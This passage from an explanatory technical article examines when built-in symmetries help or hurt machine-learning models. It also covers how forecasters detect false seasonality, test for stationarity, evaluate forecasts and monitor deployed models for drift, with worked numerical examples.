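*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that an extrinsic symmetry can help. Networks had to estimate how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. The rotation-invariant network still beat an ordinary one when the researchers tilted the view or distorted the pictures in other ways, especially with little training data. The researchers then made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the correct answer for some arrangements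 of the ducks. The reversal left a quarter of the answers unaffected, and the invariant network could get at most half of the others right, so its maximum accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Its accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

Built-in symmetry helped robots less as the mismatch grew. An equivariant robot controller worked well with moderately tilted cameras, but its performance declined as the view became flatter, particularly between 30 and 15 degrees.

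An extrinsic symmetry can also hurt performance by preventing a model from using an easy clue. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had a robot push one object to the left and another to the right, with different shades of grey marking the two sides. A controller with built-in mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary controller, which could use position directly.

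### Even a true symmetry can discard information

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for whether a dataset has preferred orientations. The test randomly rotates half of the examples and trains a small network to tell them from the untouched half. An accuracy of 50% means the network finds no preferred orientation, while one near 100% means the original examples are almost always aligned. The network's accuracy was 94% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects such as furniture, and 98% on QM9, a collection of small molecules.

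A rotated chair is still a chair, so rotational symmetry holds for ModelNet40. But training on randomly rotated copies reduced accuracy on the original test objects from 78% to 62%. On the molecules, which are also strongly aligned, the same training usually did no significant harm and often helped.

A second test by Lawrence and colleagues suggests why. They tried to predict the answer from an example's orientation alone. For the 3D objects, the predictions were right 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, so orientation contains some information about what the object is. It contained almost no information about the QM9 properties they tested. They have not yet established how strong this signal must be before a built-in symmetry does more harm than good. The result resembles that of the weather forecasts in the section on cycles, where building in a real daily cycle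 displaced information from recent readings that was more useful.

Without the symmetry, however, a model can fail silently in another way. The network trained only on aligned objects was 78% accurate on aligned test objects but 17% accurate on rotated ones. A test set containing only aligned objects would not reveal this drop.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks trained on a narrow range of orientations. The study varied the amount of training data and how far the true process departed from rotational symmetry. On other orientations, the equivariant network was more accurate than the ordinary one in at least 24 of 25 combinations. When the symmetry was exact, more training data reduced the equivariant network's error from 0.80 to 0.44 but raised the ordinary network's error from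 1.70 to 2.25. The number of training updates was fixed, so the ordinary network's error may not rise with longer training.

### Constraints that can bend

A soft constraint biases a model towards a symmetry without enforcing it. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) writes each layer's weights as a sum, A + B. A obeys the symmetry and B can take any value, but training penalises a weight in B much more heavily than an equally large weight in A, by a factor of 100,000 in the paper's experiments on physical systems. The network therefore uses B mainly for what A cannot fit.

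A simplified calculation shows why data can overcome such a penalty. Suppose a model estimates one departure from symmetry, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 25. After n observations, its estimate is n / (n + 25) times the average observed departure, which is half the average after 25 observations and 90% after 225. Under a hard constraint, the estimate stays at zero no matter how much data there is.

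Finzi and colleagues tested the method on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum. The method performed about as well as a strictly equivariant network when the symmetry was exact and about as well as an ordinary network when the symmetry was wrong. It beat both when the symmetry was approximate, such as when wind disturbed the pendulum.

The soft preference sometimes made results worse. When forecasting the motion of a simulated four-legged robot 100 steps ahead, a network with the preference had an error of 20%, compared with 16% for an ordinary network. The preference also made training unstable for a humanoid robot's controller.

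Wang, Walters and Yu relaxed the symmetry inside convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, across an image. A rotation-equivariant version also reuses each filter at every angle. Their relaxed version mixes several filters in proportions that can vary with the angle, and it penalizes large differences in those proportions between angles. If the proportions are the same at every angle, the symmetry is exact.

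They forecast simulated smoke for 20 steps, in a setting where variation in the upward force slightly broke the rotational symmetry. The table lists root mean squared errors.

| Network | Later times | New simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Strictly equivariant | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Residual pathway | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Relaxed filters | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The strictly equivariant network beat the ordinary one even though its symmetry assumption was false, and relaxing that assumption improved the forecasts further. The relaxed network also outperformed both on measurements of real jet flow. On ocean currents, all three networks performed similarly.

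Researchers still disagree about how best to relax a symmetry. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), the most common approach in many fields is to train on transformed copies of the data. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) points out that lasting relaxation leaves the finished model no longer equivariant. The model can then lose the protection against unfamiliar orientations that exact symmetry provided. *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation* (2026) questions whether a model needs to adjust its degree of symmetry to the data. Its method adds a flexible path to an equivariant model, restricts the path's influence, and examines what the path learns for signs of broken symmetry.

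### Where the likeness to forecasting holds

A fixed seasonal pattern is a symmetry, because shifting it by a full cycle leaves it unchanged. The variance bound therefore applies. In the ice-cream example, first-quarter sales of 20, 24 and 27 have a variance of 8.2. The average of the four quarters' variances is 10.9, so no model with one fixed number per quarter can have a mean squared error below that over those three years.

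A false symmetry in time can cause errors that grow as the data covers more years. Shifts in time never return to the start, so each added year gives the model another version to reconcile. If sales grow by 4 every year, a fixed seasonal pattern has a minimum mean squared error of 10.7 over three years and 132 over ten. Four quarter turns, however, bring a picture back to its starting position, so a false rotational symmetry forces a model to reconcile only four versions of each image. The minimum error for 6s and 9s stays at 10% however many digits the model processes.

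Many of these mismatches are also present from the start, unlike a future location shift. Friction acts on a pendulum from the first swing, and an upside-down 6 already looks like the 9s in the training data.

Researchers can also create the missing cases for many symmetries. They can rotate a thousand digits and ask people whether the labels still apply, or let a pendulum swing for an hour. An economist can simulate a financial crisis, but the simulation needs its own assumptions about how people would react.

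## How can a mismatch be found before a model is used?

A forecaster can check the data before choosing a model, then the fitted model, then its forecasts. The early checks take seconds but are narrow, so a model can pass several of them and still be wrong. Comparing the model's forecasts with naive ones takes longer but is usually the most informative check.

### Seasonal strength

A decomposition splits a series into a trend T, a seasonal part S and a remainder R, which add up to the data. Seasonal strength compares the remainder with the detrended series:

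seasonal strength = 1 − variance of R / variance of (S + R)

Negative values count as zero. *tsfeatures*, a package for the statistical language R, gives the airline passenger series mentioned earlier a strength of 0.94. According to *Potential periodic signals in blazars* (2026), a series with almost no seasonality has a strength close to zero only if the data cover many cycles.

The package takes the period from the sampling frequency, not from the values, so every monthly series gets a 12-month seasonal part. In the simplest decomposition, January's effect is the average of all detrended Januaries. If the data are pure noise, an average over n years has 1/n of the noise variance, so the seasonal strength is about 1/n, which is about 0.2 for five years of data and 0.5 for two.

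A random walk also gives about 1/n on average when the trend is a centred 12-month average. But a single smooth yearly wave accounts for about 63% of its false seasonal variance, compared with 18% for pure noise, so the result looks much more like a real season.

A useful test for periodicity has to start from the original data, not the extracted seasonal part. *DCD* (2026) points out that the extracted part is periodic by construction, so it almost always passes a periodicity test unless it is negligible.

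### Formal seasonality tests

Seasonality tests check whether a pattern is stronger than chance would produce. The Friedman test ranks the months within each year from 1 to 12 and checks whether some months rank consistently high or low. The modified QS test looks for positive correlation between values 12 and 24 months apart.

Any trend has to be removed before a Friedman test for seasonality, usually by replacing each value with its change from the previous month. In a series that rises every month, January ranks lowest and December highest in every year. Five years of such data give a Friedman statistic of 55, far above the 1% threshold of 24.7, even though the data have no seasonal pattern.

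In *A random forest-based approach to identifying the most informative seasonality tests*, Ollech and Webel (2020) applied six seasonality tests to changes in monthly German data. The table shows p-values for four of the tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the series has no seasonal pattern.

| Series | Modified QS | Friedman | Kruskal-Wallis | Seasonal dummies |
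|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of games and toys | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Tobacco prices | 0.687 | 0.291 | 0.912 | 0.970 |
| Energy prices | 0.024 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.001 |
| Jobs in clothing manufacture | 0.038 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.071 |

Toy sales peak every Christmas. Tobacco prices rise slowly and jump at irregular intervals when taxes change, and no test detects seasonality in them. The tests give conflicting results for the other two series. *The Dark Side of the Moon* also found significant variation in how eight tests classify the same series.

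Under a working rule in Ollech's *Package 'seastests'*, a series counts as seasonal if its QS p-value is below 0.01 or its Kruskal-Wallis p-value is below 0.002. Every series in the table meets this rule except tobacco prices.

Ollech and Webel also trained a classifier to combine the p-values of five tests, using 600,000 simulated series of 5, 10 or 20 years. It misclassified 0.8% of the non-seasonal series and 2.1% of the seasonal ones. The published version, *A Random Forest-based Approach to Combining and Ranking Seasonality Tests* (2022), found that the QS and Friedman tests were the most accurate individually. The simulated series had normally distributed noise and resembled the German central bank's data, so error rates may well be higher for series with sudden breaks.

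These tests have little data to use when the history is short. *Déjà vu* (2019) describes a forecasting method that assumes no seasonal pattern if the data cover fewer than three full cycles. This avoids false cycles but can miss real ones, as automatic ARIMA did on series with two cycles in the TimesFM-3 study.

### A spectral peak and the noise behind it

If a model finds its period from the strongest wave in the data, the forecaster needs to know how strong a wave chance alone would produce, which depends on the noise. An AR(1) series with φ = 0.6 has no cycle, but its slow waves are stronger than its fast ones. In monthly data, its yearly wave therefore has on average twice the power it would have in independent noise of the same variance. A 5% test that assumes independent noise would find a yearly cycle in about 22% of such series.

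A better test is to fit a non-seasonal model, simulate a thousand series of the same length from it, and count how many have a peak as high as the observed one. If the forecaster chose the period by looking for the highest peak, the comparison must use the highest peak at any period in each simulated series. In 60 months of independent noise, at least one of 29 frequencies will pass a test at the 5% level 77% of the time.

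Seasonal adjustment software uses a related safeguard. Ollech and Webel describe a test that compares spectral peaks with the values at neighbouring frequencies and takes some of its thresholds from simulated random walks.

Correlation can also produce what looks like a weekly pattern. *Spurious seasonality detection* (2018) attributes part of an apparent weekday effect in financial returns to the correlation structure of the data. After the returns were shuffled, no weekday stood out. Shuffling alone cannot identify the cause, because it destroys both the correlation and any real weekday effect. To separate the two, a forecaster can simulate noise with the same correlation but no weekday effect and check whether a similar pattern appears.

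### Two tests with opposite starting points

The next step is to check whether the series has a stable level. The null hypothesis of the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test is that the series has a unit root, meaning that shocks have permanent effects, as in a random walk, while that of the KPSS test is that the series is stationary. Each test measures evidence against its own null hypothesis, so running both is more informative than running one.

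| | KPSS does not reject | KPSS rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ADF rejects | Stationary | Conflict: look for a break |
| ADF does not reject | Too little evidence | Unit root |

*DCD* uses the two clear outcomes in this way. The other two leave the question open, and short series often produce them.

Suppose an AR(1) series has φ = 0.9, so it returns slowly to its mean. With 50 observations, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true value is 1.6 standard errors below 1. The ADF test requires a gap of about 2.9 standard errors, so it will usually not reject the hypothesis that the series never returns to its mean. With 200 observations, the gap is 3.2 standard errors. Four years of monthly data are therefore often too little to distinguish a slow return from no return. A forecaster who reads "not rejected" as "confirmed" will get opposite answers from the two tests.

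Both tests can be set to allow for a constant mean or a straight trend. If a series has a trend but the setting allows only for a constant mean, KPSS will tend to reject stationarity even when the values stay close to a straight line. Allowing for a trend raises the gap that ADF requires to about 3.5, which makes short series even harder to classify.

A past location shift can also make a stationary series look like a random walk, for the same reason it raised the fitted φ in the section on stability. Neither test can show whether the level will shift next year.

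### What the fitted model leaves behind

Residuals are a fitted model's one-step errors. If the model has captured the pattern, they should average zero and have no pattern of their own. The Ljung-Box test adds up their squared correlations over several lags:

Q = T(T + 2) × [r₁²/(T − 1) + r₂²/(T − 2) + … + r_K²/(T − K)]

T is the number of residuals, and r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring residuals. A large Q means the residuals still contain information that could improve the forecast.

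Testing many lags together can hide a seasonal pattern the model missed. Suppose 120 monthly residuals have a correlation of 0.3 at lag 12 and only noise at other lags. Lag 12 adds 12.2 to Q. If the test covers 24 lags, the others add about 23 by chance, for a total of about 35, just below the 5% threshold of 36.4. The QS test uses only lags 12 and 24, so 12.2 exceeds even its 1% threshold of 9.2.

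The Ljung-Box test also does not detect a constant bias, because it subtracts the mean of the residuals before calculating correlations. For example, if a monthly series follows a straight line that rises by 1 a month, with independent noise around it, the seasonal naive forecast is too low by 12 on average, but its residuals are uncorrelated at lags 1 to 11. The forecast would typically pass a test with ten lags. A plot of the residuals would show the bias, because they would scatter around 12 instead of zero.

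Plotting residuals over time can also reveal a break or growing variance, and plotting them by month can reveal a missed season. But a model flexible enough to fit the noise can leave clean residuals on its training data. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend applying the Ljung-Box test to errors on data the model has not seen. They add that overfitted models leave no autocorrelation even in these errors, so passing the test does not prove that a model is good.

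### Forecasts from many starting dates

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a model repeatedly from successive dates, using only the data available at each date. With 60 months of data, a forecaster can start after month 36, forecast the next 12 months, then move the start forward one month and repeat until the forecast reaches month 60. This gives 13 errors at each horizon instead of one. Because the forecast periods overlap, these errors contain less information than 13 independent ones would.

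The history used to fit the model can grow with each step or keep a fixed length. A fixed length discards old observations, which helps after a break but wastes data when the process is stable. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn against smoothing or decomposing the whole series before splitting it, because this lets future values influence the test forecasts. This happens, for example, when a forecaster estimates the seasonal pattern from all 60 months and then tests it on the last 24.

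The results should show the model's errors for each series and horizon next to those of the last-value and seasonal naive forecasts. Comparison with the last-value forecast can reveal that an assumed cycle is making the model less accurate, and comparison with the seasonal naive forecast can reveal a real cycle that the model fails to use. The results should also include average signed errors, because a long run of errors in one direction suggests a missed trend or shift.

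### FLAIR's published failure rules

FLAIR, from *Don't Learn the Shape* (Honda, May 2026), is one of the few forecasting models that come with instructions for when not to use them. It arranges a series in a table with one column per cycle, as folding does, and treats each cycle as one fixed shape multiplied by a changing level. It averages the last two cycles to get the shape and forecasts the level with a small regression.

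On GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, FLAIR's average error was 0.838 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, about the same as a neural network called PatchTST. But FLAIR's accuracy depends heavily on using the right period. On hourly M4 data, its MASE was 2.1 with a period of 24 hours and 16.5 with a period of 23. On monthly hospital data, though, periods of 6 and 12 months gave almost the same error, 0.83 and 0.85. Trying a deliberately wrong period is an extra check that takes little work. If the cycle matters, the wrong period should make the forecast worse.

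Honda gives three warning signs that a user can calculate from past data:

- **No detected period.** Use a pretrained model or automatic ARIMA.
- **Fewer than five complete cycles.** Use the seasonal naive forecast or a pretrained model.
- **A weak shared shape, with a score below 0.5.** A pretrained model may do better.

To calculate the shape score, FLAIR subtracts each hour's or month's average from the data. The score is the share of the remaining variation that a single pattern can explain when it is scaled up or down from cycle to cycle.

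FLAIR did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on 19 tasks. The table shows the ten worst, with errors relative to that forecast.

| Task | Relative error | Shape score | Cycles | Warning sign given | Recommended alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, weekly | 2.31 | 0.71 | 25 | Few cycles for a 52-week period | Seasonal naive |
| M4, daily | 1.60 | 0.63 | 368 | Weak shape | STL or exponential smoothing |
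| M4, hourly | 1.52 | 0.97 | 42 | Few cycles | Seasonal naive |
| Transformer, weekly | 1.45 | – | – | Few cycles for a 52-week period | Seasonal naive |
| Transformer, hourly | 1.32 | 0.52 | 500 | Weak shape | STL or exponential smoothing |
| Solar, weekly | 1.28 | – | – | Few cycles | Seasonal naive |
| Transformer, daily | 1.22 | 0.60 | 103 | Weak shape | STL or exponential smoothing |
| Transformer, 15-minute | 1.06 | 0.47 | 500 | Weak shape | STL or exponential smoothing |
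| Weather, hourly | 1.05 | 0.69 | 366 | Weak shape | STL or exponential smoothing |
| Solar, 10-minute | 1.04 | 0.93 | 365 | Zeros at night | Croston's method or a count model |

The three rules flag only one of the eight tasks with complete figures, the 15-minute transformer readings, although Honda describes every failure as diagnosable from past data. In the table, 42 cycles counts as "few" and a shape counts as weak below 0.7, but the rules set these limits at five cycles and 0.5. The paper's conclusion also uses stricter limits than the rules, with a minimum score of 0.77 and at least ten cycles. Those limits flag six of the eight tasks, but they would also exclude roughly two thirds of the benchmark's tasks, and FLAIR beats the seasonal naive forecast on most of those.

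Honda reports calibrating the decision rule, which uses shape score and number of cycles, on the Chronos benchmark, then validating it on GIFT-Eval and two other collections. The recommended alternatives look more doubtful, since the exponential smoothing methods and a version of STL all did worse than the seasonal naive forecast across GIFT-Eval. The seasonal naive forecast may still be the safer substitute. Even so, the rules could be checked only because the failures were published with measurable signs.

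### Synthetic tests for models too large to inspect

Nobody can read the assumptions of a pretrained model with hundreds of millions of parameters from its weights. A forecaster can instead measure how its forecasts respond to artificial series, the approach behind SimpleTimeBench and the experiments by Jander and colleagues. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a series that the model should handle, such as a steady yearly cycle with noise.
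2. Violate one assumption, for example by removing the cycle or shifting the level, and keep the same noise.
3. Increase the violation in stages. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses series with graded levels of trend, seasonality and other properties.
4. Measure the specific response, such as the height of any yearly wave in the forecast, and compare the error with that of the best possible forecast.
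5. Repeat with many draws of the noise.

Keeping the same noise can be difficult because many programs draw all their random numbers from one stream, so switching on a level shift can change every later value of the underlying series. Any difference in the forecasts could then come from the shift or from the new noise. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that prevents this by generating the series first and then adding shifts, outliers or gaps, with separate random numbers for each.

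Matched pairs also reduce the number of series needed. If a model's errors on the two versions have a correlation of 0.9, comparing them pair by pair takes only a tenth as many series as comparing two unrelated sets.

Tests that change one property of the data at a time can miss failures that occur only when two properties change together. For example, a model might handle a bend in the trend and a drifting cycle separately but confuse them when both are present. *LGTD* (2026) therefore combines three kinds of trend with three kinds of seasonality and tests all nine combinations.

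Sprangers and colleagues show that adding an artificial pattern to training data can identify the cause of poor forecasts. They trained two small models only on synthetic series, and both forecast hourly data badly. The training series contained no daily cycles, and adding some reduced the error by 43% to 63%.

Synthetic tests can find only the violations that somebody thinks to generate. They also cannot show how often those violations occur in the forecaster's own data, so rolling-origin tests are still needed.

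### One monthly series from start to verdict

Suppose an online newspaper has 60 months of subscriber numbers, in thousands, starting near 100. Unknown to its analyst, the number grows each month by 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. There is no yearly cycle, but the software proposes the seasonal naive forecast because the data are monthly. The checks would typically give these results:

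| Check | Typical result | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal strength | About 0.2 | No more than noise would give over five years |
| Friedman test on monthly changes | About 11, threshold 24.7 | No evidence of a season |
| ADF test, allowing for a trend | Does not reject | No evidence of a return to a fixed line |
| Residuals of the seasonal naive forecast | Average 12, about 96% positive | The forecast misses the growth |
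| Correlation of neighbouring residuals | About 0.9 | Recent values contain unused information |

FLAIR's warning signs would not reveal this mismatch. Its period check compares a 12-month pattern with a constant mean, and a constant fits a rising series so poorly that the check selects the 12-month pattern. The data contain five complete cycles, the minimum needed to pass. The shape score is about 0.98 because every month rises from year to year in much the same way. FLAIR might still forecast well while the growth lasts, since its "seasonal shape" is actually one year's growth. But if growth stopped, it could forecast a fall at the start of each year and a climb back by the end.

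The rolling-origin test determines which forecast to choose. The table shows the expected root mean squared errors, in thousands of subscribers, for the 13 starting dates described above. The third forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past monthly change once for each month ahead.

| Forecast | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
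| Last value | 2.2 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Last value plus average growth | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.9 |

An analyst who compared forecasts only at 12 months ahead would find the two naive forecasts tied and might keep the seasonal one. The shorter horizons show that the cycle adds nothing, and the third row shows that the growth is worth including. Average growth over the 60 months is nearly four standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be due to noise alone.

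The analyst therefore rejects the yearly cycle and forecasts from the latest value plus average growth. The data support growth in the past five years, but they cannot show that it will continue. If the newspaper has nearly run out of potential readers, the analyst has good reason to damp the trend, even though the undamped forecast passed every check.

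## How can a failing assumption be detected after deployment?

Forecasters can monitor a deployed model's errors, its inputs, or how often outcomes fall outside its prediction intervals. Errors are the most direct evidence, but they can't be measured until the outcomes are known. Input checks are faster, but an ordinary trend or seasonal change can trigger a false alarm. Many monitors compare new data with old, so they give no warning if the assumption was false from the start.

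### Adding up the errors

A tracking signal divides the running total of the errors, with their signs, by their average size:

tracking signal = sum of errors / mean absolute error

A tracking signal can help detect a failing assumption by showing when forecasts have become biased. It is the running sum of forecast errors divided by their mean absolute deviation. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so it moves steadily away from zero only when forecasts are consistently too high or too low. Many planners investigate when the signal rises above about 4 or falls below about -4. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes a version for planning software in which each product has its own limit.

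Suppose a shop sells about 100 units of a product a week, and its forecasts are usually off by 4 units. Demand then rises permanently by 3 units a week, but the model's forecasts stay at the old level. Each week's error is sales minus forecast.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 6 | −3 | 7 | 2 | −4 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of errors | 6 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 21 | 24 |
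| Mean absolute error | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Tracking signal | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The signal crosses the limit in week 7, when the average error is still only 5% of sales.

A signal that never resets will also raise false alarms, because the sum of unbiased errors is a random walk. After 25 weeks, about half of all unbiased forecasts would be beyond the limit. Trigg's version avoids this by using exponentially smoothed averages, which give old errors less and less weight. Trigg's signal always lies between −1 and 1, and Baylor University's *Chapter 10* gives a limit of 0.5 when each new error has a weight of 0.1. In the example, the signal would typically take about 14 weeks to cross that limit.

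The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, subtracts an allowance at each step and never falls below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − allowance)

A common allowance is half the bias worth detecting, here 1.5. The limit then determines how quickly the sum detects a bias and how often it raises a false alarm. The table applies to a sum that detects only forecasts that are too low, when the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.

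| Alarm limit | Average delay | Average time to a false alarm | False alarms a week, 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 weeks | 100 weeks | 100 |
| 25 | 15 weeks | 200 weeks | 50 |
| 40 | 25 weeks | 1,300 weeks | 8 |

A planner with one product might choose the lowest limit, but across many products that limit could raise a hundred false alarms a week, too many to investigate. Monitoring products as a group helps when the same change affects all of them. If demand for each of 100 products rises by 3 and their noise is independent, the noise in their average error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the change is obvious in the first week. But if only one product changes, the average moves by 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

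No detector is best in every respect. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors, including CUSUM, on 16 data streams. The detectors monitored the errors of classifiers, not forecasting models. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones. ADWIN, which compares older and newer errors within a window of adjustable length, found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but was slow to detect changes.

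A detector's average detection delay can be misleading because it usually leaves out the changes the detector missed. In one of Iovine and colleagues' tests, the DDM detector had a shorter average delay than the ADWIN detector (358 observations against 405), but it missed 80% of the changes, while ADWIN missed 30%.

### Comparing new errors with old ones

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, proposed a test of whether a model forecasts as well as its past fit suggested. For each forecast, the test calculates a surprise loss:

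surprise loss = new squared error − average squared error on the fitting data

It then divides the average surprise loss by its standard error. A result above 1.64 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The test also works with other measures of loss.

In the AR(1) example from the section on stability, with a noise standard deviation of 3, the one-step squared error averages 9 before the location shift of 10 and 13 afterwards. With a long fitting record, a test that looks for this rise in squared error needs about 50 forecasts for its expected statistic to reach 1.64. A test of whether the errors average zero needs only about seven, because it uses the sign of the errors, which squaring discards. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, a test for bias was also better at detecting a single lasting change in the mean. Their own test did better when the mean kept switching back and forth, and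 it was the only test they compared that could detect an increase in noise.

More noise makes forecasts less accurate but does not necessarily make the model wrong, so an alarm does not always mean that the point forecast should change. The theory also excludes random walks, and a short fitting record causes too many false alarms unless the user corrects for overfitting. If the model is refitted after a break, post-break errors enter the "old" average and make the deterioration look smaller, so Perron and Yamamoto (2018) recommend fitting the model once and keeping it fixed for the test.

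Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation based on unemployment. Using the data available to policymakers at the time, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one year ahead. Using later, revised data, they found some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one month ahead and none at longer horizons, so the result depended on which version of the data they used.

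### When outcomes arrive late

Nobody can score a 12-month forecast until a year has passed. NannyML's *Monitoring Demand Forecasting Models without Targets* points out that even last week's sales may be uncertain, because shops need time to process returns.

One remedy is to monitor the same model's one-step forecasts. After the shift in the AR(1) example, they are too low by only 2.0 on average, compared with 8.9 for the ten-step forecasts, but about seven of them are enough to show a bias. By then, the outcome of the first ten-step forecast made after the shift is still unknown.

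Another approach estimates the model's accuracy without new outcomes. Importance weighting does this by reweighting past errors to match current conditions. Suppose a sales forecast misses by 3 on average in cool weeks and by 6 in hot ones, and 20% of past weeks were hot. The average error was 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6. If half the weeks are now hot, the estimate rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. NannyML instead trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors.

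*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If a new competitor sells ice cream next door and the hot-week error rises to 12, the true average error is 7.5, but the estimate is still 4.5. The method can therefore estimate how more hot weeks will affect accuracy, but it cannot detect a change in how hot weather affects sales. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that estimates accuracy under gradual change and requests a few real outcomes when the estimate becomes too uncertain. This is a sensible compromise, although a forecaster still has to wait for next month's sales figures.

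### Comparing new inputs with training data

Drift detectors also work without outcomes, by checking whether new inputs have a different distribution from the training data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, for example, calculates the share of values below each level in both sets and takes the largest difference between the two shares.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an influential early study, tested whether detectors could identify shifts in image data, such as added noise, rotation or the removal of examples of one class. The best method ran the images through an existing classifier and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of its output probabilities. On average, it detected 19% of shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones.

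The detectors also flagged harmless changes. In one test, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The detectors found the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues left the study of data with strongly correlated neighbouring time steps to future work.

Forecasting data is usually autocorrelated, which causes false alarms in tests that assume independent values. In an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8, 50 consecutive values contain about as much information about the mean as six independent ones. A 5% test that treats the 50 values as independent would report a changed mean about half the time when nothing has changed. A trend can also cause false alarms, even if the model forecasts it perfectly, because this year's values really are higher than last year's. Seasonality has the same effect if a detector compares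 July with a whole year. Comparing July with earlier Julys or monitoring the forecast errors instead removes much of the problem.

Small batches cause false alarms even without correlation. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records that did not drift. One detector, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and measures how much the share in each has changed. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 250 or more on almost none. This is plausible, because chance alone gives an index of about 9/50 = 0.18 for a batch of 50. The usual limit is 0.2, so at least one of the 14 features in the data is likely to exceed it each day. However, Singh's false alarm counts for the KS test look too low. Testing even one feature at the 5% level should raise about 1.5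 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports at most 0.4.

*DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, argues that standard detectors such as ADWIN and DDM also struggle with gradual changes in seasonality and trend. In retail, detectors can therefore flag ordinary seasonal changes and still miss an important slow change.

### An assumption that was never true

Suppose the analyst at the online newspaper in the previous section had kept the seasonal naive forecast. Subscriber numbers grow by about 1 thousand a month, so the model would have been wrong from the start, with forecasts too low by 12 thousand on average. The table shows how four monitors would typically react after deployment.

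| Monitor | What it compares | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking signal | Errors with zero | Alarm in about the fifth month |
| Breakdown test | New errors with past errors | No alarm |
| Drift detector on monthly changes | New changes with past changes | No alarm |
| Drift detector on subscriber numbers | New numbers with past numbers | Alarm |

The breakdown test misses the problem because the errors are no larger than before, as does the drift detector on monthly changes, because growth has not changed. The detector on subscriber numbers raises an alarm, but it would have done so even if the analyst had used the correct growth model. Only the tracking signal detects the problem, because it compares the errors with those expected from an unbiased forecast, not with the model's past errors.

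A tracking signal may miss a model that forecasts poorly but has no average bias. In the section on stability, the AR(1) model with the wrong φ had no average bias but a mean squared error of 11.25. The last-value forecast would have a mean squared error of 10 on the same series, so running it alongside the model would show that the model is less accurate.

### Intervals that widen after misses

Ordinary prediction intervals stay narrow after a shift, so Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust them according to how often they miss. The method sets an interval's width from the model's past errors. For a miss rate of 10%, it uses the error size that 90% of past errors did not exceed. After each outcome, it updates the miss rate used for the next interval:

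next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. With a target of 10%, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" proves that the long-run share of outcomes falling outside the method's prediction intervals approaches the target whatever the data do. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, the share after T forecasts is within 181/T of the target, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 after 10,000. In practice the method can do much better. The paper reports that it performed well on all 12 stocks whose volatility it was used to forecast. For Fannie Mae, coverage stayed near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis,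 while the coverage of fixed-rate intervals did not.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also notes, so high coverage in calm periods can still offset low coverage in crises. The method can also meet its target with useless intervals. If the rate starts at 10%, 23 misses in a row push it below zero and make the next interval infinitely wide.

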